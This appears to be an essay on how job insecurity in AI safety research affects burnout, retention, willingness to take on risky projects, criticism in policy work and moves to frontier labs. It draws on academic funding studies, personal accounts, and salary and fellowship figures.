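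The stakes of the work can also make people anxious. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work feels like enough. Someone with a permanent contract could feel the same. But some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, so the stakes may trouble people more when they can do nothing about them.

Long hours and immersion are another possible cause. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* draws on a summer its author spent at the Generator Residency. It reports a fair amount of burnout there and suggests that being surrounded by the subject made it harder for some people to switch off. But the residents were also living on a stipend for about three months, so the account can't show whether the burnout came from immersion or insecurity.

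The comparison with academia suggests that strain on this scale can occur without the added burden of thinking about human extinction. In an international survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, though few postdocs work on extinction risks. Postdocs often have long hours as well as insecure jobs, so the similarity does not show that insecurity is the cause.

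Surveys find that job security matters to researchers. *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which young particle physicists' biggest concerns were a lack of long-term planning, stability and job security. Physicists on two-year contracts spend much of their time settling into a new country and looking for the next job, and those on contracts of a year or less have to start looking almost as soon as they arrive. *Permanent contracts and job satisfaction in academia* finds from a large survey of researchers across Europe that those with permanent contracts are more satisfied with their jobs, other things being equal.

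Insecurity therefore probably adds to the strain in AI safety, where terms are often even shorter, but the Greenberg survey cannot show how much. Asking respondents how many months of pay they had left, and whether they had ever gone without pay, might have helped.

### A researcher who ran out of funding

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes how a programmer who writes as rmoehn left the field after a funding gap. He had spent four years in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher in the field, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Rmoehn had settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover his social insurance and savings for periods without funding.

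When this money ended, rmoehn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to support himself while it ran from March to May. For family reasons he did not want to move, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely.

A reader asked him what would have made a difference. He replied that more funding would have let him continue, and he thought he would have, especially with a suitable collaborator. He later considered spending three months improving his machine-learning skills so he could return to alignment. But the pandemic had started, and what he called his "income risk aversion" led him to take a software job as soon as possible. He does not report burnout, so in his case the funding gap led him to leave.

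But the gap had its own causes. By his own account, his results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to keep paying him, and he knew too little mathematics and machine learning. He came to think his biggest strategic mistake was chasing results and jobs from the beginning instead of first spending two years studying the basics. Short grants encourage that mistake because renewal depends on showing results. But he also disliked reading research papers and enjoyed building software, so a longer grant might only have postponed his departure.

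His account shows that the mechanism is plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell how common it is. The reader who questioned him suspected that most people in his position would quit after a few years without better support, but called this a wild guess.

### What happens to lab staff when a grant is late

The best causal evidence comes from American biomedical research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham et al., 2024) studied university labs that relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. Each lab had a single R01, the NIH's standard grant for a research project. The paper compared labs whose grant was renewed without a break with labs whose new money came more than 30 days after the old money ran out.

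Tham and colleagues linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data to follow everyone who worked in the labs, from professors to students. They then compared how employment changed in the two groups before and after the renewal date. This design accounts for any constant difference between the groups, such as one having older staff. The comparison could still be biased, because a lab already in difficulty might also submit a weaker application and wait longer for an answer.

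A funding gap raised the probability that a person was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. For trainees (postdocs and graduate students), the increase was 6.1 points. Some of the people whom the gap pushed out of US employment would have left later anyway, but about half appear to have left the country for good, and they became much less likely to publish.

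Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Trainees and other workers who were not professors lost the most.

In the study, a late grant pushed people out mainly when they had temporary contracts and nobody could pay them from other funds. The effect on employment was small for professors, many of whom have permanent contracts. In labs with several grants, a gap in one had no measurable effect on employment, presumably because the head of the lab could pay people from another.

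This is good evidence for the second link in the chain, that a gap leads some people to leave. But even among trainees, the great majority did not leave the workforce because of the gap.

### Fixed-term contracts and departure

A temporary contract might push people out even if their pay never stops. This is hard to measure because people who accept temporary contracts may differ from those who hold permanent ones. One natural experiment avoids much of this problem, though it comes from outside the research sector. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how temporary work contracts could impact your livelihood* (2022) describes a major Japanese airline that put all its new staff on temporary contracts when industry policy changed, so the type of contract did not depend on the person. Staff who joined after the change left at a much higher rate than those who joined before it.

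A 2010 reform in Italy replaced open-ended posts for assistant professors with fixed-term ones. *The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics* (2025) compares people with a PhD in economics to graduates in less academic fields. After the reform, the economists became significantly less likely to enter Italian academia and more likely to take academic posts abroad or jobs in government and business. The reform also set minimum publication requirements for promotion, which may have deterred some people. The result concerns people who never joined Italian academia rather than people who left it.

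Evidence from Germany covers researchers already in universities, but its method is weaker. The federal government's periodic report on young scientists identified fixed-term contracts as one of the main reasons they leave academia, according to Research Professional News' *Fixed contracts force young researchers to delay family plans* (2021). This agrees with the natural experiments, but it does not show how many of those who left would have stayed if they had permanent contracts.

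### How well the comparison fits AI safety

An independent researcher is in a similar position to a trainee in a lab with one grant, but has even less protection because there is no university or lab head to find money elsewhere. Funders can take several months to decide and pay, so funding gaps of more than 30 days can easily occur.

Every lab in the NIH study eventually got its money, but an AI safety grantee often waits without knowing whether any will come, and may then be rejected. Someone with no savings should be more likely to leave the field in this situation than when a renewal is merely late.

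Job options outside the field also differ. Biomedical staff who lost their funding and found other work in the United States earned less, whereas an engineer who returns to ordinary software work may well earn more than the grant paid. Better alternatives should make leaving more common because they make it less painful, but they also let people build up savings and wait for the next grant. Theorists and policy specialists have fewer such options, and their position is probably closer to that of the biomedical trainees.

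Some people are committed enough to the mission to work through a funding gap without pay, as the organizers of AI Safety Camp did for a whole edition. Fewer people leave as a result, but they still bear the hardship, and the strain may push some of them out later.

Visas can also keep people where they are. Tham and colleagues found that foreign-born staff were less mobile than US-born colleagues after a funding gap, though they caution that visa rules may not be the whole reason.

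The NIH study mostly measured whether people still worked in the United States at all, so its 3-point effect is not an estimate of how many people leave AI safety. Funding gaps probably cause some early-career researchers on a single grant to leave, but it is unknown whether the share is closer to 1% or 20%.

### Departure as useful sorting

Some departures are good for both the person and the field. A short grant lets someone find out in a few months whether they are good at research and enjoy it. If not, leaving frees money and scarce supervision for somebody else. On this view, a steady flow of people trying the work and moving on is a better sign than no departures at all.

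rmoehn's account offers some support for this. He found software satisfying because he could tell when it worked, but always doubted that his research was useful. One newcomer who read *I'm leaving AI alignment* concluded that they should enter the field properly only if their personal fit seemed good. Leaving need not be permanent. Another reader had decided by about 2005 that they were not cut out for alignment research and became a software engineer, then returned in 2017 to work on alignment unpaid in their spare time.

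*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares young scientists whose NIH applications fell just below the funding line with those whose applications fell just above it. One near miss predicted more than a 10% chance of disappearing from the NIH system permanently. Yet the near-miss applicants who carried on published work with substantially higher impact over the next ten years than the narrow winners did. Sorting could explain part of this difference, if less determined applicants were the ones who left, but the paper concludes that the setback itself seems to have improved those who persevered.

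However, the same result is evidence against calling these departures useful. The two groups had almost identical scores, so reviewers had very little reason to think the people who disappeared were worse scientists than those they funded. Narrowly missing a grant may have selected for determined people, but it could also have selected for people with savings or a partner with a steady job.

Losing people to insecurity is useful only if those who leave are mainly the ones who fit the work least. Insecurity also drives out people who have children, lack savings, or have excellent offers elsewhere. In Italy, the reform had its largest effect on the most talented economists, presumably because they had the best alternatives. Those who took the new fixed-term posts tended to publish more in high-ranking journals, so the pressure may have made up for part of the loss.

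Short trials are also an unreliable test of ability. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) models scientists competing for opportunities on the strength of their past output. With long-term contracts and appraisal, careers in the model last at least 94% of the maximum length. At the most short-term setting, where only very recent output counts, they last at most 6% of it. These are the extremes of a simplified model, but it is realistic that one unlucky project can end an able person's career when the appraisal period is short.

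Applicants can learn at least something about their fit for the field from a considered rejection, but almost nothing from a late payment or a funder's collapse. About 80% of fellowship alumni have stayed in the field, but nobody seems to have asked the rest why they left, so we can't tell from the retention rate how many left for either reason.

The collapse of FTX offers a possible test, because its fund had paid some grantees but not others. If timing mostly determined who was paid, comparing how many in each group still work in AI safety would show how losing a grant affects people a funder had judged worth supporting. Apparently no one has made that comparison.

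## Does insecurity make researchers avoid risky work?

Insecurity may also change what people work on while they stay in the field. A researcher who has to apply for another grant in three months has a reason to choose a project that will look good by then, even if a slower and less certain one would be more valuable.

A risky project here means one that is likely to fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded, not one that might cause harm. The argument that short grants discourage such projects has three premises: risky projects tend to show results late, funders decide on renewals early, and those decisions depend mostly on results that funders can see. If all three are true, someone who tries a risky project on a short grant will usually have little to show at renewal. The conclusion that people on short grants will therefore choose safe projects also assumes that researchers respond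 to these odds, rather than doing the work they believe in and hoping for the best.

### A three-year example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has to choose between two projects. The safe project has a 90% chance each year of producing a result worth 1. The risky project ends once it produces a result worth 10. The chance of that happening is 10% by the end of the first year and 50% by the end of the third.

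If the funder stops paying after any year without a result, the safe project is worth 0.9 in the first year. The researcher has a 90% chance of reaching the second year and an 81% chance of reaching the third, so those years add 0.81 and about 0.73, for a total of about 2.44. The risky project has only one year in which to succeed, so it is worth 10% of 10, or 1.

| Funding | Safe project | Risky project |
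|---|---|---|
| Stops after a year without a result | about 2.4 | 1 |
| Guaranteed for three years | 2.7 | 5 |

Under the strict rule, the risky project is the better choice only if its result would be worth more than about 24. With three guaranteed years, the result would only have to be worth more than 5.4. The strict rule therefore deters researchers from projects whose results would be worth between 5.4 and about 24.

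This counts only the value of the research. The researcher's own income is a further reason for caution, because under the strict rule the chance of losing funding after a year is 10% on the safe project and 90% on the risky one.

Most funders are less strict than this. Suppose the risky project has a 30% chance of success by the end of the second year, and the funder sometimes renews a grant after a year without results. The risky project becomes the more valuable choice once the chance of such a renewal exceeds about 52%. So a funder could change the decision without guaranteeing three years of funding, but only if researchers believed it would renew grants more often than not after a year without results.

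### Manso's model of innovation

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a more general version of this problem. A person works for two periods, and in each one can use either a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new method with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but if it does, the person learns that it is probably better than the old one and keeps using it. If it fails, they go back to the old method.

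For example, suppose the conventional method works 60% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 90%. Under Manso's formula, a person who is sure of keeping their job for both periods should try the new method even if its initial chance is only 46%. They accept a chance of success 14 percentage points lower in the first period to gain information they can use in the second. If a first failure meant dismissal, the new method would need an initial chance of about 51%, because the person could no longer go back to the conventional method.

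Manso then adds an employer, and a worker who may be tempted to do nothing. The best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. A worker who fails at first and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes workers towards conventional methods, so it can help or hinder innovation, depending on which effect is larger. More security therefore does not always produce bolder work in this model.

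Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory game in which participants ran a lemonade stand and had to find the best location for it. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* also reports evidence that the threat of termination can undermine the incentive to innovate. Participants on a fixed wage lost nothing by failing, but they did less well than those who could also gain from later success. If the same is true of researchers, a long grant should work better when using it well leads to a reward, such as a further grant or a permanent job. However, participants in the game had much less at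 stake than a researcher who could lose a year's income.

### How late the results come

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that the NIH would stop funding him if he didn't get strong data in time. He had the data within four years, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

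*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biomedical scientists. The standard NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years, and reviewers are unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large research charity, appoints people, usually for five years at first, and lets them change projects. Its first review is lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and a scientist's achievements predicted renewal only at the second review. Scientists it drops get two more years of reduced funding.

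For about three years after their appointment, HHMI scientists published no more than similar scientists who relied on the NIH. They pulled ahead only after four or five years. This supports the premise that risky work shows results late, at least in biomedical laboratories. Some HHMI scientists said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had started new projects immediately.

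In AI safety research, a risky experiment on an existing AI model can give an answer within weeks, so a short grant may suit it well. It could take years to find out whether a new theory of how intelligent agents reason is useful. Job insecurity should therefore discourage risky theory more than risky experiments.

The premise about early renewal decisions is much easier to accept. Even the shorter grants in the HHMI comparison last at least three years, whereas someone on a six-month individual grant may have to reapply after three months. Capecchi would have had to reapply seven times on six-month grants before his four years were up.

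### How funders treat risk at renewal

The best evidence on whether funders penalize risk comes from *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025). They measured risk in four ways across more than 100,000 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015, then compared how often the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants and the least risky tenth.

| Sign of risk in the funded work | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
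|---|---|---|
| Papers with both very high and very low citation counts | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A move away from the scientist's own earlier work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topics that few other scientists were studying | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The penalty was larger for new investigators on most measures, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists who had moved into a new area with the reviewers' approval faced about the same penalty as those who had not. A funder that approves a risky move may therefore not forgive a bad outcome.

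But novel work, meaning work on recently introduced concepts, had a better chance of renewal, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. A researcher can therefore please reviewers with something new, as long as it works and stays fairly close to what the reviewers already know.

The study cannot prove that risk itself caused the lower renewal rates, because weaker scientists may also produce more erratic results. The penalty remained after Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for the number and quality of papers, although it shrank in some cases. The true penalty may be larger, because some of the measures leave out projects that failed so badly they produced no papers. Even the riskiest grants had roughly a one in three chance of renewal or better, so the NIH was much more forgiving than the funder in the strict version of the three-year example.

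AI safety funders may be even more forgiving, because they often know the person and can judge the quality of the attempt, as happened with Alexander Turner at the Long-Term Future Fund. But an applicant they don't know has to persuade them on paper. In an online discussion of how to fund alignment research, a participant who had spoken to funders said that most decisions relied on fairly superficial signs. If so, a project that is hard to explain could suffer even if the funder doesn't object to risk.

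### Do researchers change their behaviour?

Even if funders penalize risky work, researchers might not change what they do. The HHMI comparison tests this using what scientists published under each kind of funding.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on the NIH. They removed people who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

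By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. In a separate comparison, HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Better scientists would produce more successes under any scheme, but the extra failures suggest that the HHMI scientists were taking more risks. Their research topics also changed more than the other group's.

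The main weakness of this comparison is that HHMI picks people it expects to do exceptional work. The comparison can adjust for differences in scientists' records, such as earlier highly cited papers, but HHMI's judges may have recognized people who were about to try something new anyway. The appointments also came with more money, more freedom and better feedback. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* points out that even if the award caused the success, the comparison cannot show whether the length or the amount of the funding was responsible. Per dollar, HHMI scientists published no more papers than the others.

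The result is also hard to apply to AI safety because everyone HHMI appointed already had a tenured or tenure-track post, so losing the award did not usually mean losing their job. The comparison is good evidence that a generous package encourages outstanding scientists to take risks, but much weaker evidence that giving a newcomer 12 months of funding instead of six would do the same.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 US professors how an imaginary new grant would change their research. To isolate the effect of the grant's length, they randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes from a list of five. Just over half chose riskier projects, but on average the grant's length had almost no effect on that choice.

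Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks. When the grant was nearly three times as long, their willingness rose about 10 percentage points more than that of professors without tenure. Myers and Tham conclude that long grants and job security work best together. Among all professors, changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% shifted any of their choices by only one or two percentage points.

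This survey is the strongest evidence against expecting longer grants alone to produce much bolder work. A professor without tenure still has to impress a tenure committee, however long the grant lasts, and an independent researcher with a two-year grant may still have to impress a future employer. But the independent researcher's grant is also their job, so lengthening it removes more insecurity than it would for a salaried professor. The survey's shortest grant was two years, so it didn't test the effect of moving from six months to two years. The professors' predictions about their own behavior may also be wrong.

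Longer grants also made professors less likely to say they would speed up their work. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years may consider that a serious drawback.

Evidence from Europe and Japan suggests that junior researchers can respond to better funding too. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes a study of the European Research Council, whose grants last up to five years. Early-career scientists who won one were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but the study found no such effect for established scientists. In Japan, projects with competitive grants were more novel on average than those with internal block funding, but among low-status scientists they were less novel. Neither comparison isolates the effect of security, but both are consistent with funding terms mattering more to people without an established reputation.

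Researchers often say that insecurity makes them cautious. Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science* describes a survey of about 350 geographers in Britain. One respondent said that fixed-term contracts had created pressure to work on topical, "buzz worthy" issues. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% of surveyed scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. These answers show that many researchers feel pressure, but people may blame their contracts for caution that has other causes.

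Researchers also avoid risky work because moving into a new area is hard, even with a secure job. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. An interpretability researcher with ten years of guaranteed pay would still have good reason to hesitate before switching to theory.

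### What changes after tenure

Tenure is the closest thing in research to complete job security, so comparing professors' work before and after it is another test. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines for five years on either side of the tenure decision. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic afterwards, although almost all of them also continued an old one. Their papers became more likely to combine earlier research in unusual ways, which is a common measure of novelty.

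At the same time, a smaller share of their papers reached the most-cited 5% in their field. Riskier research could explain this, because more of it fails, but so could professors making less effort once they had tenure. In mathematics, economics, sociology, political science and business, professors also published less after tenure, whereas output in laboratory-based fields stayed high.

Tripodi and colleagues caution that the link between tenure and novelty is a correlation. The trend in how many papers researchers publish reverses sharply around the year they get tenure, even among people who get it at different ages, but novelty rises without an obvious break. This makes it harder to attribute the extra novelty to tenure rather than to growing experience or a larger network of collaborators. Everyone in the main sample had also passed a demanding selection process, so the results may not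 apply to people who get job security at the start of their careers.

Insecurity can also produce good work. Professors tended to write their most-cited paper in the years before tenure, when they had several years of salary ahead of them and a tenure decision at the end. An independent researcher on six-month grants faces similar pressure but doesn't have several years of salary ahead.

### Grants for speculative work

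Individual grants in AI safety have paid for speculative research that few employers would support, which is a serious objection to the argument that insecurity makes researchers avoid risky work. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* was written by a researcher who drew on systems biology, economics and chaos theory to study agency. It argues for working independently because nobody yet knows the right way to think about alignment, so the field needs people who are not committed to an existing organization's strategy. A staff researcher with a permanent contract may have much less freedom to try an odd idea.

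EA Funds also expects most grants from its Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing, and occasional large successes to make up for the rest. If funders think this way, they have no reason to prefer low-risk applications.

This is a good answer for first grants but a weaker one for renewals. A funder can accept that most projects will fail and still decline to renew the grants of people whose projects failed. In the three-year example, one year of the risky project is worth 1 on average, while one year of the safe project is worth 0.9. A funder with plenty of new applicants could therefore do slightly better by paying for one-year gambles, even though nine out of ten grantees would lose their income. Guaranteeing the risky project three years would be better still, at about 1.7 per year of pay. However, the funder would have to wait longer and could not move its money to someone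 else in the meantime.

A funder's tolerance of failure protects researchers only if a failed project doesn't count against them when they next apply. Figures on how often people win a second grant after their first project fails would help to establish whether it does.

The objection also depends on who chooses to live on grants. People who want to pursue unusual ideas may be more willing to accept insecurity in return for freedom. Grant-funded researchers could then do riskier work than staff at established organizations but still be more cautious than they would be with longer grants, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect of insecurity. A better test would follow similar applicants to the same funder who happened to receive grants of different lengths.

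### Criticism in policy work

A policy project can be safe in the sense used so far and still be risky for the person who does it. A policy researcher can finish a useful report on time but damage their prospects by criticizing a company or official who might have hired them next. Azoulay and Greenblatt make a similar distinction with the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century doctor who wanted colleagues to wash their hands. His idea involved little technical risk, but he put his career at great risk by contradicting his colleagues.

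People working in AI policy plausibly have an incentive to stay quiet because the field has few employers. A fellow with a few months of funding left who publicly attacks both the frontier labs and the government may have to rely on nonprofits for their next job. Criticizing Coefficient Giving could make that job harder to find, since it funds so many of those nonprofits. The fellow might be wrong about how employers would react, but could still soften a report out of fear.

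A case from outside AI safety shows how this fear can arise. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank that had received money from Google, parted with its Open Markets team after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European antitrust fine against the company. New America's president denied that Google had influenced the decision. The team set up its own institute, and support from other donors allowed it to keep criticizing large technology companies.

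A longer contract would help less with work that might anger an AI company than it does with slow research, because it postpones the next job search but future employers can still find what the person wrote. A strong fallback option gives better protection. A lawyer who can return to private practice has less to fear than someone whose whole career has been in AI policy fellowships. A foreign fellow who needs a new visa sponsor has the most to fear.

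Policy staff with permanent jobs may also hold back criticism to keep their access to officials, to follow their employer's position, or because they believe private persuasion works better. But speaking out can help a career, because advocacy groups may prefer to hire people who have taken a clear public stand. The research on grants and tenure measures citations and topics rather than willingness to criticize the powerful, so it cannot show the net effect of these incentives. Researchers could learn more by surveying fixed-term and permanent staff at the same organizations about whether they had dropped or softened a criticism in the past year, whom it concerned, and what they were afraid of losing.

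## Moves from grant-funded work to frontier labs

Someone who leaves a six-month grant for a frontier lab escapes much of the insecurity of grant-funded work. The job has no end date and comes with health insurance, and the company can often sponsor a visa. The lab also offers high pay and access to the newest AI models, so the move alone doesn't show that the person left because of insecurity.

A push is something about the current work that makes someone want to leave, such as a grant that is about to end, a lack of benefits, or a visa that depends on a small nonprofit. A pull is something about the lab that would attract even someone with ten years of guaranteed funding: pay, shares in the company, computing power, experienced colleagues, or influence over models that the public will use.

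Job insecurity can push people out of grant-funded work, but they move to a frontier lab only if one wants to hire them and they prefer it to their other options. When rmoehn's alignment funding ran out, he took an ordinary software job.

Some reasons are hard to classify. Health insurance can be both a push and a pull, since the worker may lack it and the lab may offer it. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". That is a push, but a longer grant would not make the work less solitary. A practical test is whether the person would still have moved if the grant-funded work had come with several years of pay and ordinary benefits.

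### What labs and nonprofits pay

In employers' 2026 job advertisements, the gap in base salary between the labs and the best-paying nonprofit is smaller than one might expect. METR, which tests whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, competes directly with the labs for staff. FAR.AI, another nonprofit research institute, pays considerably less.

| Employer and post | Base salary | Equity |
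|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000 to $500,000 | yes |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $295,000 to $500,000 | yes |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548 to $503,116 | no |
| FAR.AI, research lead | $170,000 to $270,000 | no |
| Anthropic, public policy | $265,000 to $295,000 | yes |

The research salaries come from job postings by Anthropic (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*), OpenAI (*Researcher, Alignment*), METR (2026) and FAR.AI (*Research Lead*). The policy salary comes from an Anthropic posting.

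METR's benefits are close to the labs' too. METR's *Careers* lists health insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave and a pension contribution that matches the employee's up to 8% of salary. OpenAI offers up to 24 weeks of leave to birth parents and 20 to other parents. METR can probably also sponsor foreign researchers for H-1B visas outside the lottery. A researcher whom METR would hire therefore has little reason to prefer a lab for its base pay or benefits.

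METR cannot match the equity that frontier labs offer. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that safety staff at the labs earn as much as their colleagues on other teams, but that nonprofits pay less, which he called a "nonprofit tax". He would bet that mid-level safety staff at the labs make over $1 million a year, but he had no private data.

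The top of FAR.AI's salary range for a research lead, who would run a team, is $25,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's range for an alignment researcher. The gap is much wider for people on stipends. MATS's extension pays $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year, which is a little over a quarter of Anthropic's advertised minimum salary. Many fellows on the extension would not yet qualify for the Anthropic job, which requires significant engineering experience.

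High pay also provides financial security. A researcher earning $350,000 who kept living on $92,000 a year could save enough in one year, even after tax, to cover the next year without any income. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey, who was about to join Anthropic's alignment research, listed savings among the reasons, after the value of the work and experience with frontier models. A few years at a lab could make it easier for such a person to take risks later.

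Pay for policy jobs is harder to compare. The bottom of Anthropic's range overlaps with the top of what Kairos pays for senior posts in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the Kairos posts involve running programmes and an organization, and most policy nonprofits are not in the Bay Area. The pay gap is probably much larger for a fellow at a Washington think tank.

### How many fellows join labs

Anthropic also recruits through its own four-month fellowship, in which fellows choose from projects that Anthropic researchers propose. It has advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, or roughly $67,000 over the four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS's summer 2026 programme paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, about a third as much per week, although it also covered housing and meals.

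More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. That share of 200 people would be about 70 hires. In an earlier version of its fellowship advertisement, Anthropic put the share at over 40% for the first cohort, so it may have fallen as the programme grew.

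A one-in-three chance of a permanent job is a strong reason to choose this fellowship over another, but it is little evidence of whether insecurity drives people into labs. Kidd put the programme's acceptance rate at about 2%, so the fellows are an unusually strong group, and many presumably applied because they already wanted to work at Anthropic. Anthropic also watches them work for four months before deciding whom to hire. It says it has helped many other fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

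MATS had 446 alumni by early 2026. Around 10% of them had co-founded an AI safety start-up and 80% stay in the field, but MATS has not broken down that 80% by type of employer. The share at frontier labs is therefore unknown and could be anything from a small minority to more than half.

Joining a lab doesn't always mean joining its safety team. The 2024 survey report lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, or making models more powerful. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and another combined pretraining with alignment. The third was helping safety start-ups at an incubator, so the category was loose. The safety field would lose a worker if someone moved into pretraining alone.

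### The 2023 warning

In early 2023, not long after FTX collapsed, someone who often advised people on AI safety careers said in an online discussion that they feared scarce independent funding would lead more people to join the labs, even if a lab was not their best option. The adviser also warned that the labs' safety teams would gain money and prestige, which could make it harder for people to judge their options impartially.

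The warning was fairly mild. The adviser thought some lab safety teams were doing reasonable work, and that money was still easier to get for independent alignment research than for most independent research in other fields. The adviser was worried about people who were close to undecided, because a rejected grant application could decide the choice for them.

The same discussion also contains evidence that insecure funding is not the only reason grant-funded researchers want to work at labs. An independent researcher in London had come close to getting jobs at DeepMind and another AI company, but got neither. Another participant considered independent research the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but could not find a full-time position. For people like these, the grant was a substitute for a lab job, and more secure funding might not have changed where they wanted to work.

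Funding has grown since then. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, a job advertisement for grantmakers, reports that the team made $40 million in grants one year and expected to make more than $130 million the next, with further growth in 2026. The money supports organizations and individual projects. But the labs have grown too. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and thought that starting pay at the labs had risen well above the $370,000 of a few years earlier. Grant-funded workers may therefore have less reason to leave because of job insecurity but more reason to join a lab, so a rise in moves to labs would not prove the warning right.

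Nobody who moved to a lab in 2025 or 2026 appears to have publicly named job insecurity as the reason. The alumnus in the 2024 survey who mentioned savings comes closest, but did not mention trouble with grants. The respondent who found short-term grants too stressful did not mention moving to a lab.

If people don't mention job insecurity when they announce a move to a frontier lab, that is only weak evidence that insecurity is unimportant. They have good reasons to talk about the mission and their new colleagues instead of the health insurance they lacked. They may also find it hard to separate their own motives, since an attractive offer can make a grant they had tolerated feel unbearable.

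### Telling push from pull

A useful first step would be to check whether researchers move to labs more often near the end of their grants. Suppose 100 researchers have one-year grants and 12 of them move to labs during the year. If the end of the grant made no difference, about three of the 12 would move in the last three months, so nine moves in that period would be strong evidence that it mattered.

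Such a cluster would still not prove that insecurity caused the moves, because someone who had always wanted a lab job might finish the promised research before leaving. The date of the first application to a lab would be better evidence than the date the job started, because hiring at the top labs can take three to six months, by Kidd's estimate. A researcher who applies in the first month of a secure one-year grant is probably attracted by the lab job itself, while one who applies the week after a failed renewal is more likely to be leaving because of insecurity.

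A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a renewal with those who narrowly missed one. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second joined a lab within a year, losing the grant would explain the 15-percentage-point difference, as long as the groups were otherwise alike. Comparing all successful applicants with all rejected ones would be misleading because labs and funders both prefer strong researchers. People who lose grants may therefore be less able to get lab jobs, which could hide a real effect of losing a grant on moves to labs.

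Funders could compare how often applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant later joined a frontier lab. They already have the application scores and decision dates, and could find many applicants' later employers on LinkedIn. They would need many close decisions, though, because few people join a lab in any one year. No funder seems to have published such a comparison.

Comparing METR's staff with researchers on six-month grants could also test whether job insecurity drives moves to labs, because METR's staff have secure jobs with base pay close to the labs'. If both groups left for labs at about the same rate, insecurity would probably not be the main cause. The comparison would have to adjust for experience, since METR's staff are likely to receive more job offers.

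### Moves out of labs, and insecurity inside them

People also give up lab jobs for less secure work. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* announced that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

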